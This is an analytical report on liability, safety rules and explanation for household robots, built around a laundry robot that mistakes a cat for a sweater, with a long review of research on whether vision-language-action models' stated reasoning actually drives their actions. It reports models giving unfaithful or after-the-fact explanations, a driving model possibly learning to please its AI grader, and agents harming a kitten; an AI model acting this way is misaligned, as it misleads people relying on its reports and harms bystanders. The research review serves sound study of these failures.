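A family that wants to sue someone other than a company in the supply chain, such as a neighbour who started the robot carelessly, can't rely on the Directive and would have to prove fault under national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of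 the European Parliament are divided over bringing it back.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable if a product departs from its intended design, even if the seller took care. A robot that mistakes cats for laundry because of how its maker trained it would more likely have a design defect. The claimant would then usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design, which might be one with a weight sensor in the wrist, would have reduced the risk. American courts allow broad access to the other side's documents and can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself. They generally treat pets as property, and most limit the owner's compensation to the animal's market value or reasonable vet's bills.

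### The Machinery Regulation and household appliances

Liability law applies after an accident, whereas safety law sets conditions a robot must meet before it can be sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It has requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can work with some autonomy. Their makers must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves, keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and ensure that people can correct it at any time. An outside body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

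Such machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions made by their software-based safety systems. The maker must keep these records for one year after collection. A separate log of interventions in the machine and safety software installed after the sale must remain available for five years.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A maker that doesn't change its cat detector after training it in the factory could argue that the detector doesn't evolve. The Regulation's aims include protecting domestic animals "where appropriate", but its detailed requirements are mostly about people. For example, it defines a danger zone as a place where a person's health or safety is at risk. So it isn't clear whether a maker would have to record why its robot classified a cat as a sweater.

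A bigger problem is that the Regulation may not cover the laundry robot in the first place. Article 2 excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Nearly any robot with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment, so the question is whether it is also a household appliance. The Regulation gives no definition. The European Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive, which had a similar exclusion, describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and doesn't include garden machinery. If authorities continue to read the exclusion this way, the results would be roughly as follows:

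| Robot | Does the Machinery Regulation apply? |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner for the home | Probably not |
| Robotic lawn mower | Probably |
| Humanoid sold only for housework at home | Unclear |
| The same humanoid sold to hotels and care homes | Probably |

A humanoid that does laundry performs a housekeeping task, which favours excluding it. But it can also walk around, lift heavy objects and operate other machines, so its dangers are very different from those of a dishwasher. Its maker can't be sure which rules apply until a court or the Commission settles the question.

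Even if a robot falls outside the Machinery Regulation, the EU's Radio Equipment Directive requires it to be built to protect the health and safety of people and domestic animals. If a robot breached that requirement and killed a cat, the owner might be able to use the breach to have the court presume that the robot was defective. But the directive has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's requirements for recording a self-evolving machine's safety decisions.

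### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that control the safety of products. It originally applied these requirements directly to machinery, alongside the machinery rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), which took effect on 27 July 2026, ended this overlap. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

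*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The transfer doesn't by itself cause a delay, because the same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028. But a robot covered by the Machinery Regulation that goes on sale in early 2027 will initially have to meet only that Regulation's requirements.

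The AI Act still applies directly to high-risk AI in radio equipment, but this would probably not bring most of the excluded household robots under the high-risk rules. A product's AI is high-risk by this route only if the product needs an outside assessment for health and safety reasons, and makers of radio equipment may generally assess its safety themselves.

### ISO 13482

Engineers also work from ISO 13482, the personal-care robot standard. Compliance is voluntary but can help a maker show that it took recognised precautions. According to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the first edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. A laundry robot would fit the description of a mobile servant.

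The ISO standard deals mainly with hazards to people. It covers domestic animals only "where appropriate" and groups them with property as "safety-related objects", so it gives designers no reason to prioritise an animal's safety over furniture. According to the ISO summary, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed in 2014.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still the published one in June 2026. ISO's *Robotics* shows that its replacement was then a final draft covering service robots for both personal and commercial use. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so a maker designing a robot now should check which edition is in force.

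### Where the law requires an explanation

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to imposing a duty to explain. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. This requirement is one of several ergonomic principles meant to reduce discomfort and stress, and it covers only planned actions. A robot that mistook a cat for laundry could comply by announcing that it was loading the washing machine because its owner had asked it to. The Regulation doesn't require an explanation after an accident. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Voluntary standards such as IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, go further.

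Otherwise, the family needs evidence, such as the records of safety decisions that the Machinery Regulation requires the maker to keep. The Regulation intends these records for national authorities, which may request them only to check that the machine complies. The family could ask a court to order their disclosure under the Product Liability Directive, though the maker might object that the Regulation limits their use. The maker has to keep the records for only one year, while a claimant normally has three years to sue, so the records may be gone before the family requests them. The family should therefore ask the maker as soon as possible to preserve them.

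A court can order a maker to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, which Reed Smith notes may mean compiling or classifying it as well as handing over documents. For the laundry accident, the maker might produce a timeline of camera images, labels and gripper commands. This could show that the robot had labelled the cat as a sweater, but not why. If the maker couldn't explain the label either, that might help the family, because the technical complexity could support a presumption in their favour. The maker would then have to rebut that presumption without being able to explain the robot's mistake.

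## Why robots should explain their actions, and what a good explanation contains

If a robot washes a family's cat with the laundry, the family will want to know why, even if no law entitles them to an answer. The robot might report, "I classified the heap as laundry." This explanation may be true, and it would help an engineer repair the robot, but it doesn't show that putting the cat in the drum was acceptable or that nobody was at fault.

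### Causes, justifications and excuses

When people ask for an explanation, they may want a cause, a justification or an excuse. A cause is something that produced the action. A justification is a reason the action was right, or at least permissible. If a robot bruises a cat by gripping it hard, the fact that the cat was falling out of a window could justify the grip. An excuse concedes that the action was wrong but gives a reason not to blame whoever did it, for example that they couldn't have known better.

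The explanation "I classified the heap as laundry" gives a cause of the robot's action. It can sound like a justification because the classification, if correct, would have been a good reason to load the heap. In philosophy, a motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on, and a normative reason is a consideration that actually favours the action. The mistaken classification gave the robot a motivating reason to load the cat, but it had no normative reason to do so.

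The misclassification doesn't excuse the robot, since on most views a robot can't be blamed. It may help to excuse the maker, but not if the maker let the robot keep working in a room too dark for its camera. The family therefore needs to know more than the label the robot assigned before it can judge anyone.

### Why this and not that

A complete list of the accident's causes would include the owner's instruction, the electricity supply and the cat's liking for warm clothes. Hardly anyone who asks "why did you do that?" wants the whole list. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, cite a review of psychology and social science by Tim Miller, which found that people's explanations are contrastive. They explain why one thing happened instead of another. The same question can therefore need different answers, depending on the alternative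 the person has in mind:

| What the owner wants to know | An answer that would help |
|---|---|
| Why did you load the cat instead of leaving it on the floor? | I labelled it as a sweater |
| Why did you load that heap instead of the one in the basket? | The heap on the floor was closer |
| Why did you start the wash instead of waiting for me? | I took "load the machine" to mean "load it and run it" |

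The last answer could help the owner prevent another accident even if the robot's perception never improved.

A good contrastive answer identifies something that would have led to the other outcome if it had been different. Suppose a robot stops whenever its score for "cat" is above 0.25, and it gave this heap a score of 0.20. It carried on instead of stopping because the score was below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.15 would have saved the cat. The robot can't explain why the threshold was 0.25, because the maker chose it.

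### The argument for a duty to explain

The case for requiring robots to explain their actions can be put in three steps:

1. People exposed to a robot's actions have a claim to the means of predicting, correcting and contesting them.
2. They need the robot's reasons to do these things.
3. So the robot must be able to supply its reasons.

The first step is plausible because the people in a home bear the risk of the robot's mistakes, and some of them, such as visiting children, didn't choose to have it there. A cat is also at risk but can't use an explanation, so its owner has to use one on its behalf.

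The second step is weakest for prediction, since people predict lifts and traffic lights well from experience. Reasons matter more when somebody has to correct a robot. If it drags a cat across the floor, the remedy depends on whether it mislabelled the cat or overlooked that the cat was lying on a sleeve. People who don't know what a robot is doing can also make things worse. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 43 errors. Users stepped in to help the robot in 44% of them. Some of this help caused new errors, without the helpers realising they were responsible. A family also needs reasons to contest a robot's action, since they can hardly dispute a decision without knowing what it was based on.

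Even if both premises are true, they show only that somebody must supply the reasons. One objection is that the maker should supply them, since a machine can't owe anyone anything. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 is compatible with this view. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues (2021) describe in *IEEE P7001*, the information may come from the system "or its designers".

The objection is right that the duty lies with the maker, since only the maker can justify leaving out a weight sensor or choosing a threshold. But the maker isn't in the laundry room when the robot picks up the cat, and an explanation that arrives three weeks later can't help anyone open the door in time. The maker's explanation will also depend on what the robot recorded. Makers must therefore build robots that can give the reasons for their actions, and must answer for the design themselves.

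Another objection is that nobody expects a washing machine to explain its actions, so a sufficiently reliable robot shouldn't have to either. Winfield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. They decide it needs a manual and an interactive guide but no means of answering questions, because it has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

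The washing machine is acceptable, though, more because it does the same few things every time than because it is reliable. A laundry robot chooses its actions based on how it interprets a room that keeps changing, so even its correct actions may puzzle people. Some users of the coffee robot thought it had made an error when it took two cups, but its designers had it use two so that a full cup wouldn't be too hot to hold. Even a reliable robot will have some accidents if it is used in 100,000 homes, and people will still need to contest them. A simpler robot that washed only what its owner had put in a particular basket would have much less to explain.

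### Explanations and unearned trust

The hardest objection to answer is that a fluent explanation can make people trust a robot that doesn't deserve it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite a 2020 study in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested how people react when a robot shows awareness of its own failures. Each of 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, which placed four of the seven pieces. The team programmed the robot to fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper fully and carried on as if holding a piece. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each failure once.

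Each participant also experienced three reactions from the robot. With no awareness, it carried on without comment. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing. With full awareness, it named the mistake, apologised, and corrected the mistake if it was a wrong placement or a failed grasp.

After the first puzzle, which had no failures, participants rated their trust in the robot at an average of 6.66 out of 7 and its intelligence at 4.67 out of 5. After the first failure, the averages fell to 5.69 and 4.19. When the robot failed to grasp a piece or put it in the wrong place, participants trusted it significantly more if it had acknowledged the problem. A vague admission did about as well as a full diagnosis with a repair, but neither made a significant difference after a freeze. Participants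 also rated the robot as less intelligent when the second failure was of a different kind from the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

These results support the objection, because the team had scripted the admissions along with the failures. Participants rated the robot as more reliable and competent for noticing mistakes that it hadn't really noticed. The team had also told them beforehand that the robot could detect some of its errors, which made the admissions more convincing.

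A robot's silence about its mistakes could also mislead people. One participant commented that a wrongly placed piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". An owner who sees a robot carry a bundle of laundry without hesitating might make the same mistake and assume that the cat isn't in it. It is uncertain how far the results apply to such a case, because Tabatabaei and colleagues deliberately chose failures that couldn't hurt anyone. The full awareness condition also combined an explanation with an apology and usually a repair, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

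The objection shows that more trust is the wrong goal. A good explanation should make an owner trust the robot less when it is guessing, for example by reporting that it couldn't see under the towel. An invented reason also fails the original argument's standard, because nobody can use it to predict, correct or contest what the robot does. Robots should therefore give faithful explanations, which report what produced the action and are much harder to provide than fluent ones.

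### Showing that a harm was an accident

Another reason for robots to explain their decisions, Hutler and colleagues argue, is that explanations can assure people that a harm the robot caused was an accident and "not intended or by-design".

An explanation can help show whether a perception error caused the harm. If the robot's records show that it had labelled the cat as a sweater, it did not plan to harm a cat. The family has a more worrying problem, and the engineers need a different repair, if the records show that the robot had labelled the cat correctly and loaded it anyway.

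A robot's explanation can't rule out its design as the cause of the harm. Suppose a robot harms a cat and reports, "I classified the heap as laundry." That would be true even if its maker had given it no label for animals, or had knowingly accepted more missed cats in exchange for fewer false alarms. To find out whether the design was at fault, the family needs the maker's test results and reasons for accepting them.

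Hutler and colleagues also want robots to explain harms they have avoided. A physical therapy robot should be able to explain why it didn't break a patient's bone, and its explanation should mention the injury it was trying to avoid. Such explanations are useful because they can show when a robot avoided harm only by luck. Suppose a laundry robot leaves the cat on the floor and explains that the grey cushion was too big for the drum. The owner now knows that the robot can't recognise the cat and might have put a smaller one in the machine.

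By their standard, an explanation should be easy to understand but detailed enough for engineers to update the robot's software. A single explanation may not do both, because the owner needs to know that the robot mistook the cat for a cushion, while the engineer needs the images, the scores and the software version.

### IEEE 7001 and the "why did you do that?" button

IEEE 7001-2021 deals with this problem by setting separate requirements for different audiences. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published the standard in March 2022. It covers all autonomous systems, from care robots to credit-scoring software, and distinguishes five audiences:

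- users
- the general public, including bystanders
- the people who certify that a system is safe
- investigators of incidents and accidents
- lawyers and expert witnesses

The standard has a scale for each audience, from 0 (little or no transparency) to 5. The table gives the levels for users, following *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), and for investigators, following Winfield and colleagues' summary of the draft.

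| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information about how the robot works, such as a manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the robot has just done | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
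| 4 | A brief explanation of what the robot would do in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the context | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' scale distinguishes what happened from why it happened. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

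At Level 3 for users, the robot has a "why did you do that?" button. When the user presses it or asks aloud, the robot explains its last action in speech or text. At Level 4, the robot answers questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?", so the user can learn in advance how it will behave.

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer either question fluently, so the remaining difficulty is making the answer true. The draft requires this by defining transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action. Level 4 answers deserve particular suspicion. Before GPT-6 Astra hit the cat with the microwave door, it would probably have given a reassuring answer to "what would you do if the cat were in the way?" A robot could also honestly say that it would stop for any cat in the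 laundry and still fail to recognise one.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a laundry robot with a good manual and no other transparency could qualify. Winfield and colleagues say a claim of compliance alone is misleading, and want makers to state the level for each audience. They expect systems that could do more harm to need higher levels, and recommend an ethical risk assessment to set the levels.

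Designers may also find the levels hard to apply. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems, and most of those who answered agreed that transparency for users was important (30 of 36) and difficult (23 of 36). They then interviewed 22 of them about one of levels 1 to 3 in an example taken from the standard. Only four found the level appropriate, and about half found it appropriate only under certain conditions. One asked about level 3, "but which granularity do you go for?" The examples were about content moderation and credit scoring, so robot designers might react differently. But the question also applies to a laundry robot, which could respond to the button with "I'm doing the laundry" or with a list of pixel values.

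### What to include in an explanation

Wang and colleagues asked people which kind of answer they would want. In an online survey, 33 students and academics read about a robot doing kitchen chores in ways they might not expect. In one example, the user asks the robot to clear used cups from a table, and it goes to the dishwasher first. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and answered whether they wanted an explanation. They then rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5:

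| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher example, the key factor is that the dishwasher is closed, which answers the contrastive question of why the robot didn't go to the table first. "I'm going to the dishwasher" only repeats what the user can see, and "I'm cleaning the kitchen" would be equally true if the robot had gone to the table. A robot might satisfy the EU's Machinery Regulation by announcing that it is loading the washing machine because its owner asked it to, but these participants found that kind of explanation almost useless.

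When a robot has mislabelled a cat, naming the key factor also reveals the mistake. An owner who hears "There is a sweater on the floor" can see at once that the sweater is the cat, but would not learn this from "I'm doing the laundry".

### When to explain

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.30. One more point would raise a 50% chance of wanting an explanation (odds of 1 to 1) to 77% (3.3 to 1), and an 80% chance to 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is 1.93 to 5.62, but it may be too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and answers from the same person are likely to be similar. Wang and colleagues describe no scenario in which anyone got hurt, so their results show what people want from a robot that puzzles them, and a family whose cat had died might want much more.

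The team used these findings to design a method for robots whose software stores beliefs, goals and plans as separate items. To decide when to explain, the robot keeps a list, for each action, of what a user would expect it to do next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it beforehand and adds it to the list so it won't explain the same sequence again. Different users can have different lists, since the person who asked for a clean kitchen will expect things that a visitor won't.

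To decide what to include in an explanation, the robot collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and the larger plans that this one serves. It then looks through the remaining steps for the first one that will change one of those conditions. In the dishwasher example, the condition is that the door is closed and opening it changes that, so the robot can explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it. The team built this into a simulated household robot but has not yet tested its explanations on users.

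The method would probably give no warning in the laundry case. A robot that has picked up a sweater is expected to put it in the drum, so if the robot has mistaken the cat for a sweater, the sequence of actions in its software still looks ordinary. The list can only detect unusual actions, so it would miss a usual action performed on the wrong object.

People may not notice such a mistake either. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a disposable bottle in the bin. Before and after each video, participants bet two dollars either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss. The team combined each bet with the participant's confidence in a score from −5 to 5. Among participants who saw only a failure in the first video, the average score changed as follows:

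| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to pick up the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos flask | +0.19 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, because the overall difference narrowly missed the study's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. But 42% of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos thought it had succeeded. That robot handled the wrong object smoothly, as would one that mistook a cat for laundry. After watching the robot succeed in two more videos, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence, although it had never apologised or explained anything.

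The users of the coffee robot were more alert. They reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, perhaps because they were waiting for a drink and the errors were easy to see. Even so, they first reacted an average of 19 seconds after the error became visible, and a laundry robot could shut the door in that time.

A robot should therefore give its reasons before any step that would be hard to undo, even one that seems routine, and not only when a surprised owner asks why. Before starting a wash, it could list the items it has identified in the drum. An owner who had put out three sweaters and heard the robot count four would have a reason to look. The list would be useless if nobody was at home, and people might stop listening after a few hundred loads. To keep their attention, the robot could mention only what was unusual, such as a sweater it has no record of washing before.

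## Whether a robot's explanation is true, and how to check it

Suppose a robot picks up a sleeping cat with the laundry and reports, "I took it for a sweater." This explanation is faithful only if the wrong label caused the grasp, which the owner can't tell from the report alone. The robot might pick up all soft objects on the floor, whatever label it gave them, and have produced the explanation because it fits the situation. Researchers test explanations by changing a robot's images or its stated reasons and checking whether its actions change as they should. After an accident, they can do this only if someone kept a record of what the robot sensed and did.

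### Useful reasons and true ones

Some VLAs write a few sentences of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the robot chooses its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

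Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, compared three versions of OpenVLA on simulated robot-arm tasks. The model completed 62.0% of the tasks without written reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned before acting, and 69.2% when it chose its action first and explained it afterwards. In the last version, the explanation couldn't have influenced the action, which the model had already chosen. Lin and colleagues think that learning to explain improved the model's internal processing during training. An explanation written afterwards can still be true, but nothing in this design ensures that it is. A maker that cared only about task completion would choose this design anyway, because it had the highest completion rate.

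A faithful explanation can still be wrong about what is in the room. A robot might report, "There is a sweater on the floor, so I'm picking it up," when the object is actually a cat. The explanation is faithful if the robot grasped the cat because it had mislabeled it as a sweater.

### A causal definition

Foutter and colleagues describe faithful reasoning as a chain from the robot's observation to its action. Their driving model writes three steps in between. For a laundry robot, the chain might be:

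| Symbol | Step | Laundry example |
|---|---|---|
| o | Observation | A camera image of a cat asleep on the floor |
| z₁ | Description | "There is a grey sweater on the floor" |
| z₂ | Justification | "It is dirty, so it belongs in the wash" |
| z₃ | Decision | "Put it in the drum" |
| a | Action | The arm lifts the cat into the drum |

The reasoning is faithful if each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it. To test this, an experimenter overwrites one step, zₖ, with a different statement, zₖ′, and lets the model continue from there. The definition requires that

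p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)]

where "do" means that the experimenter has made the replacement, and E is the average over the later steps that the model might write after zₖ′. In words, the robot must act as the new reason leads it to act, and the image must not pull it back to the original action. If the experimenter changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", a driving model must turn right.

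Taken literally, this is too strict for a robot that handles objects. "Put it in the drum" doesn't give the sweater's position to the nearest centimetre, so the robot also has to use the image to move its arm. A workable version would require the stated reasons to determine what the robot does, and let it use the image for details such as where to place the gripper.

### The consistency score

Overwriting every step is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues use a substitute. They take five pairs of steps and ask whether the members of each pair fit together. R is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and the score is the product:

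F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

A single mismatch therefore makes the score zero. The last pair is the movement and the justification, which are compared directly. If a robot wrote that a blouse was delicate, decided to put it in the drum and then hurled it in, the movement would fit the decision but not the justification.

Foutter and colleagues argue that a chain must have a perfect score to be faithful, because each step of a faithful chain comes from the one before. If a perfect judge found a mismatch, at least one step must not have come from the step before it.

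But a perfect score doesn't prove the explanation is true, because a robot can give consistent reasons for an action that has a different cause. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up any soft object on the laundry-room floor, while another part of its network describes whatever is there. When the robot finds a real sweater, it writes that there is a sweater, that the sweater is dirty and that it should go in the drum, and then puts it there. All five pairs fit, yet the robot would have done the same whatever it had written.

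The laundry accident also shows that an explanation can be faithful without a perfect score. The image shows a cat and the description mentions a sweater, so a judge comparing them would set R(o, z₁) to 0. The total would then be 0 even if the wrong label caused the grasp and the explanation was completely faithful. The proof in effect assumes that a faithful robot never misreads its images. A low score can therefore mean that the robot misread the image or that its reasons don't control its actions, and an investigator has to check which pair failed.

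### The evidence from driving

Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For 200 road scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The team then checked which version had predicted the more accurate path. The extra training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Steering improved most reliably when the explanation also improved, but the team calls the link inconclusive. The comparison shows that better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations, though it can't show what caused any particular path.

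The team then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, and used its verdicts as an additional reward for a driving model. On about 20,000 new scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this driving model's responses passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The paper reports these gains as 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The driving model trained with Pinocchio's verdicts had a path error nearly 4% higher than the model rewarded only for accuracy.

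Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also graded the results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. A bigger concern for household robots is that the driving model's descriptions matched the image in only 69.2% of responses, compared with 76.9% for the model trained to reason like an expert. Its advantage came from matching its movements to its reasons. A laundry robot like this would act on its stated reasons more consistently but could still describe a cat as a sweater.

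For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used image-editing software to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model responded appropriately to the hazard in both its written reasons and its path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for the best rival. These counts are too small to establish a difference between the models. The new model responded in its path in about 21 scenes and in its written reasons in about 12, so in at least nine scenes it reacted to the hazard without giving it as a reason.

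All these tests concern driving, and they score predicted paths without letting the car move. The results would carry over to homes only if several conditions held. The robot would have to write its reasons before acting and then use them, unlike the agents in LBJ-Bench, which write their thoughts after choosing their actions. Its behaviour would have to fit a manageable list of decisions, like "yield" and "change lane" in driving, but a single chore can involve hundreds of grips and contacts. A judge would also have to be able to tell whether a movement fitted its reason, but lifting a cat can look much like lifting a sweater.

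### Erasing the cat

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe two tests that would suit the laundry robot. In one, after a driving model names an object as a reason for its action, they erase the object from the camera images and run the model again. In the other, they edit the model's reason and leave the images unchanged. An engineer could run both tests on images saved from a home, without putting a cat at risk.

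Suppose the engineer erases the cat, leaving a bare floor. There are four possible results:

| Stated reason | Action | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both depended on the cat's image, but the reason may not have caused the action |
| Changes | Stays the same | The reason follows the scene, but the action doesn't follow the reason |
| Stays the same | Changes | The action depended on something that the reason doesn't reflect |
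| Stays the same | Stays the same | The robot may be repeating a habit, or the edit may have left a trace such as a shadow |

The first result is the most encouraging but also the easiest to misread. If the cat is no longer there, a robot that picks up anything soft will stop reaching for it and stop mentioning a sweater, even though its explanation had no effect on how its arm moved.

The engineer could also replace the cat with a real sweater of the same size and colour. If the robot mistook the cat for a sweater, its words and movements should barely change. If it grips the sweater much more firmly than it gripped the cat, its explanation, "I took it for a sweater", is at best incomplete, because part of the network was distinguishing the two.

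### Changing the reason

To find out whether the words affect what the robot does, the engineer keeps the cat in the image and changes "grey sweater" to "sleeping cat" in the robot's reasoning. If the robot now leaves the cat alone, the label helped control the action. If it carries on, the words may have no influence, or the robot may not treat cats differently from clothes. The second is realistic, since agents in LBJ-Bench often mentioned a kitten and harmed it anyway. To tell the two apart, the engineer can try a statement that should stop any robot from reaching, such as "The floor is empty."

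The robot might also do something unrelated, such as turning its wrist. In that case, its words would be affecting its movements, but not because of what they mean.

Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so Manalu and colleagues also reword each reason without changing its meaning. They calculate

Δ = d(changed reason) − d(reworded reason)

where d is how far the path moves from the original. In an invented example, changing "sweater" to "cat" moves the gripper's path by an average of 30 centimetres, and changing "sweater" to "pullover" moves it by 4. The effect of the meaning is 26 centimetres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 40 centimetres, the change of meaning has about 65% as much effect as taking away the robot's sight.

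Deleting a model's stated reason is a poor test of whether that reason influenced its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more of them. Once the researchers accounted for this, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence.

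### What these tests have found

The closest evidence to household work comes from DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release something with what the arm's fingers did next. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in 76.1%. Some of the cases with little movement may not be errors, because an arm can announce a grasp while it is still approaching the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain. A laundry robot with this fault could announce that it was releasing a cat while tightening its grip.

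Karnik and colleagues also edited the model's reasoning in 100 episodes. The model completed 86% of them with its own reasoning, 91% when the team swapped words such as "grasp" and "release", 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant. The edits changed many of the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the new words implied.

Other models depend heavily on their reasoning. When Lin and colleagues gave a driving model reasoning that didn't match the scene, its F1 score for choosing directions fell from 72.1 to 11.8. The score fell to 16.8 when they kept the model's own reasoning but randomly changed its directions.

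Studies disagree about whether the stated reasons of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 influence its driving. Karnik and colleagues found that correcting its reasoning as it wrote cut collisions in difficult scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) also concludes that the reasons influence its driving. Manalu and colleagues found only a weak connection in the four models they tested, including this one. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports almost identical paths after researchers inserted contradictory reasons, such as reasons for emergency braking and for rapid acceleration. Different scenes and measures may explain part of the disagreement, since changing the reasons can have a small effect compared with blanking the cameras and still prevent some collisions. The drop in collisions is harder to reconcile with the finding in *CausalDriveBench* that the reasons had no measurable effect.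 A maker should therefore test its own robot on its own tasks rather than rely on a result for a similar model.

*VLADriveBench* describes a trade-off in connecting actions strongly to reasons. If a laundry robot's written reasoning controls its arm and it calls a cat a "sweater", it will put the cat in the drum. If the reasoning doesn't control the arm, the robot may not act on some of its written mistakes, but its explanations are unreliable. The strong connection seems preferable for a laundry robot if something checks the reasoning before the arm moves. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that predicted with 85.4% accuracy whether DeepThinkVLA's reasoning was correct, and used it to steer the model towards better reasoning. Claims about whether the robot was holding an object became much more accurate, but the arm's success rate barely changed (from 78.9% to 78.3%), because its actions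 didn't reliably follow the corrected reasoning.

### The ethical black box

To rerun an accident, an engineer needs the images that the robot received at the time. Winfield and Jirotka (*The case for an ethical black box*, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without it.

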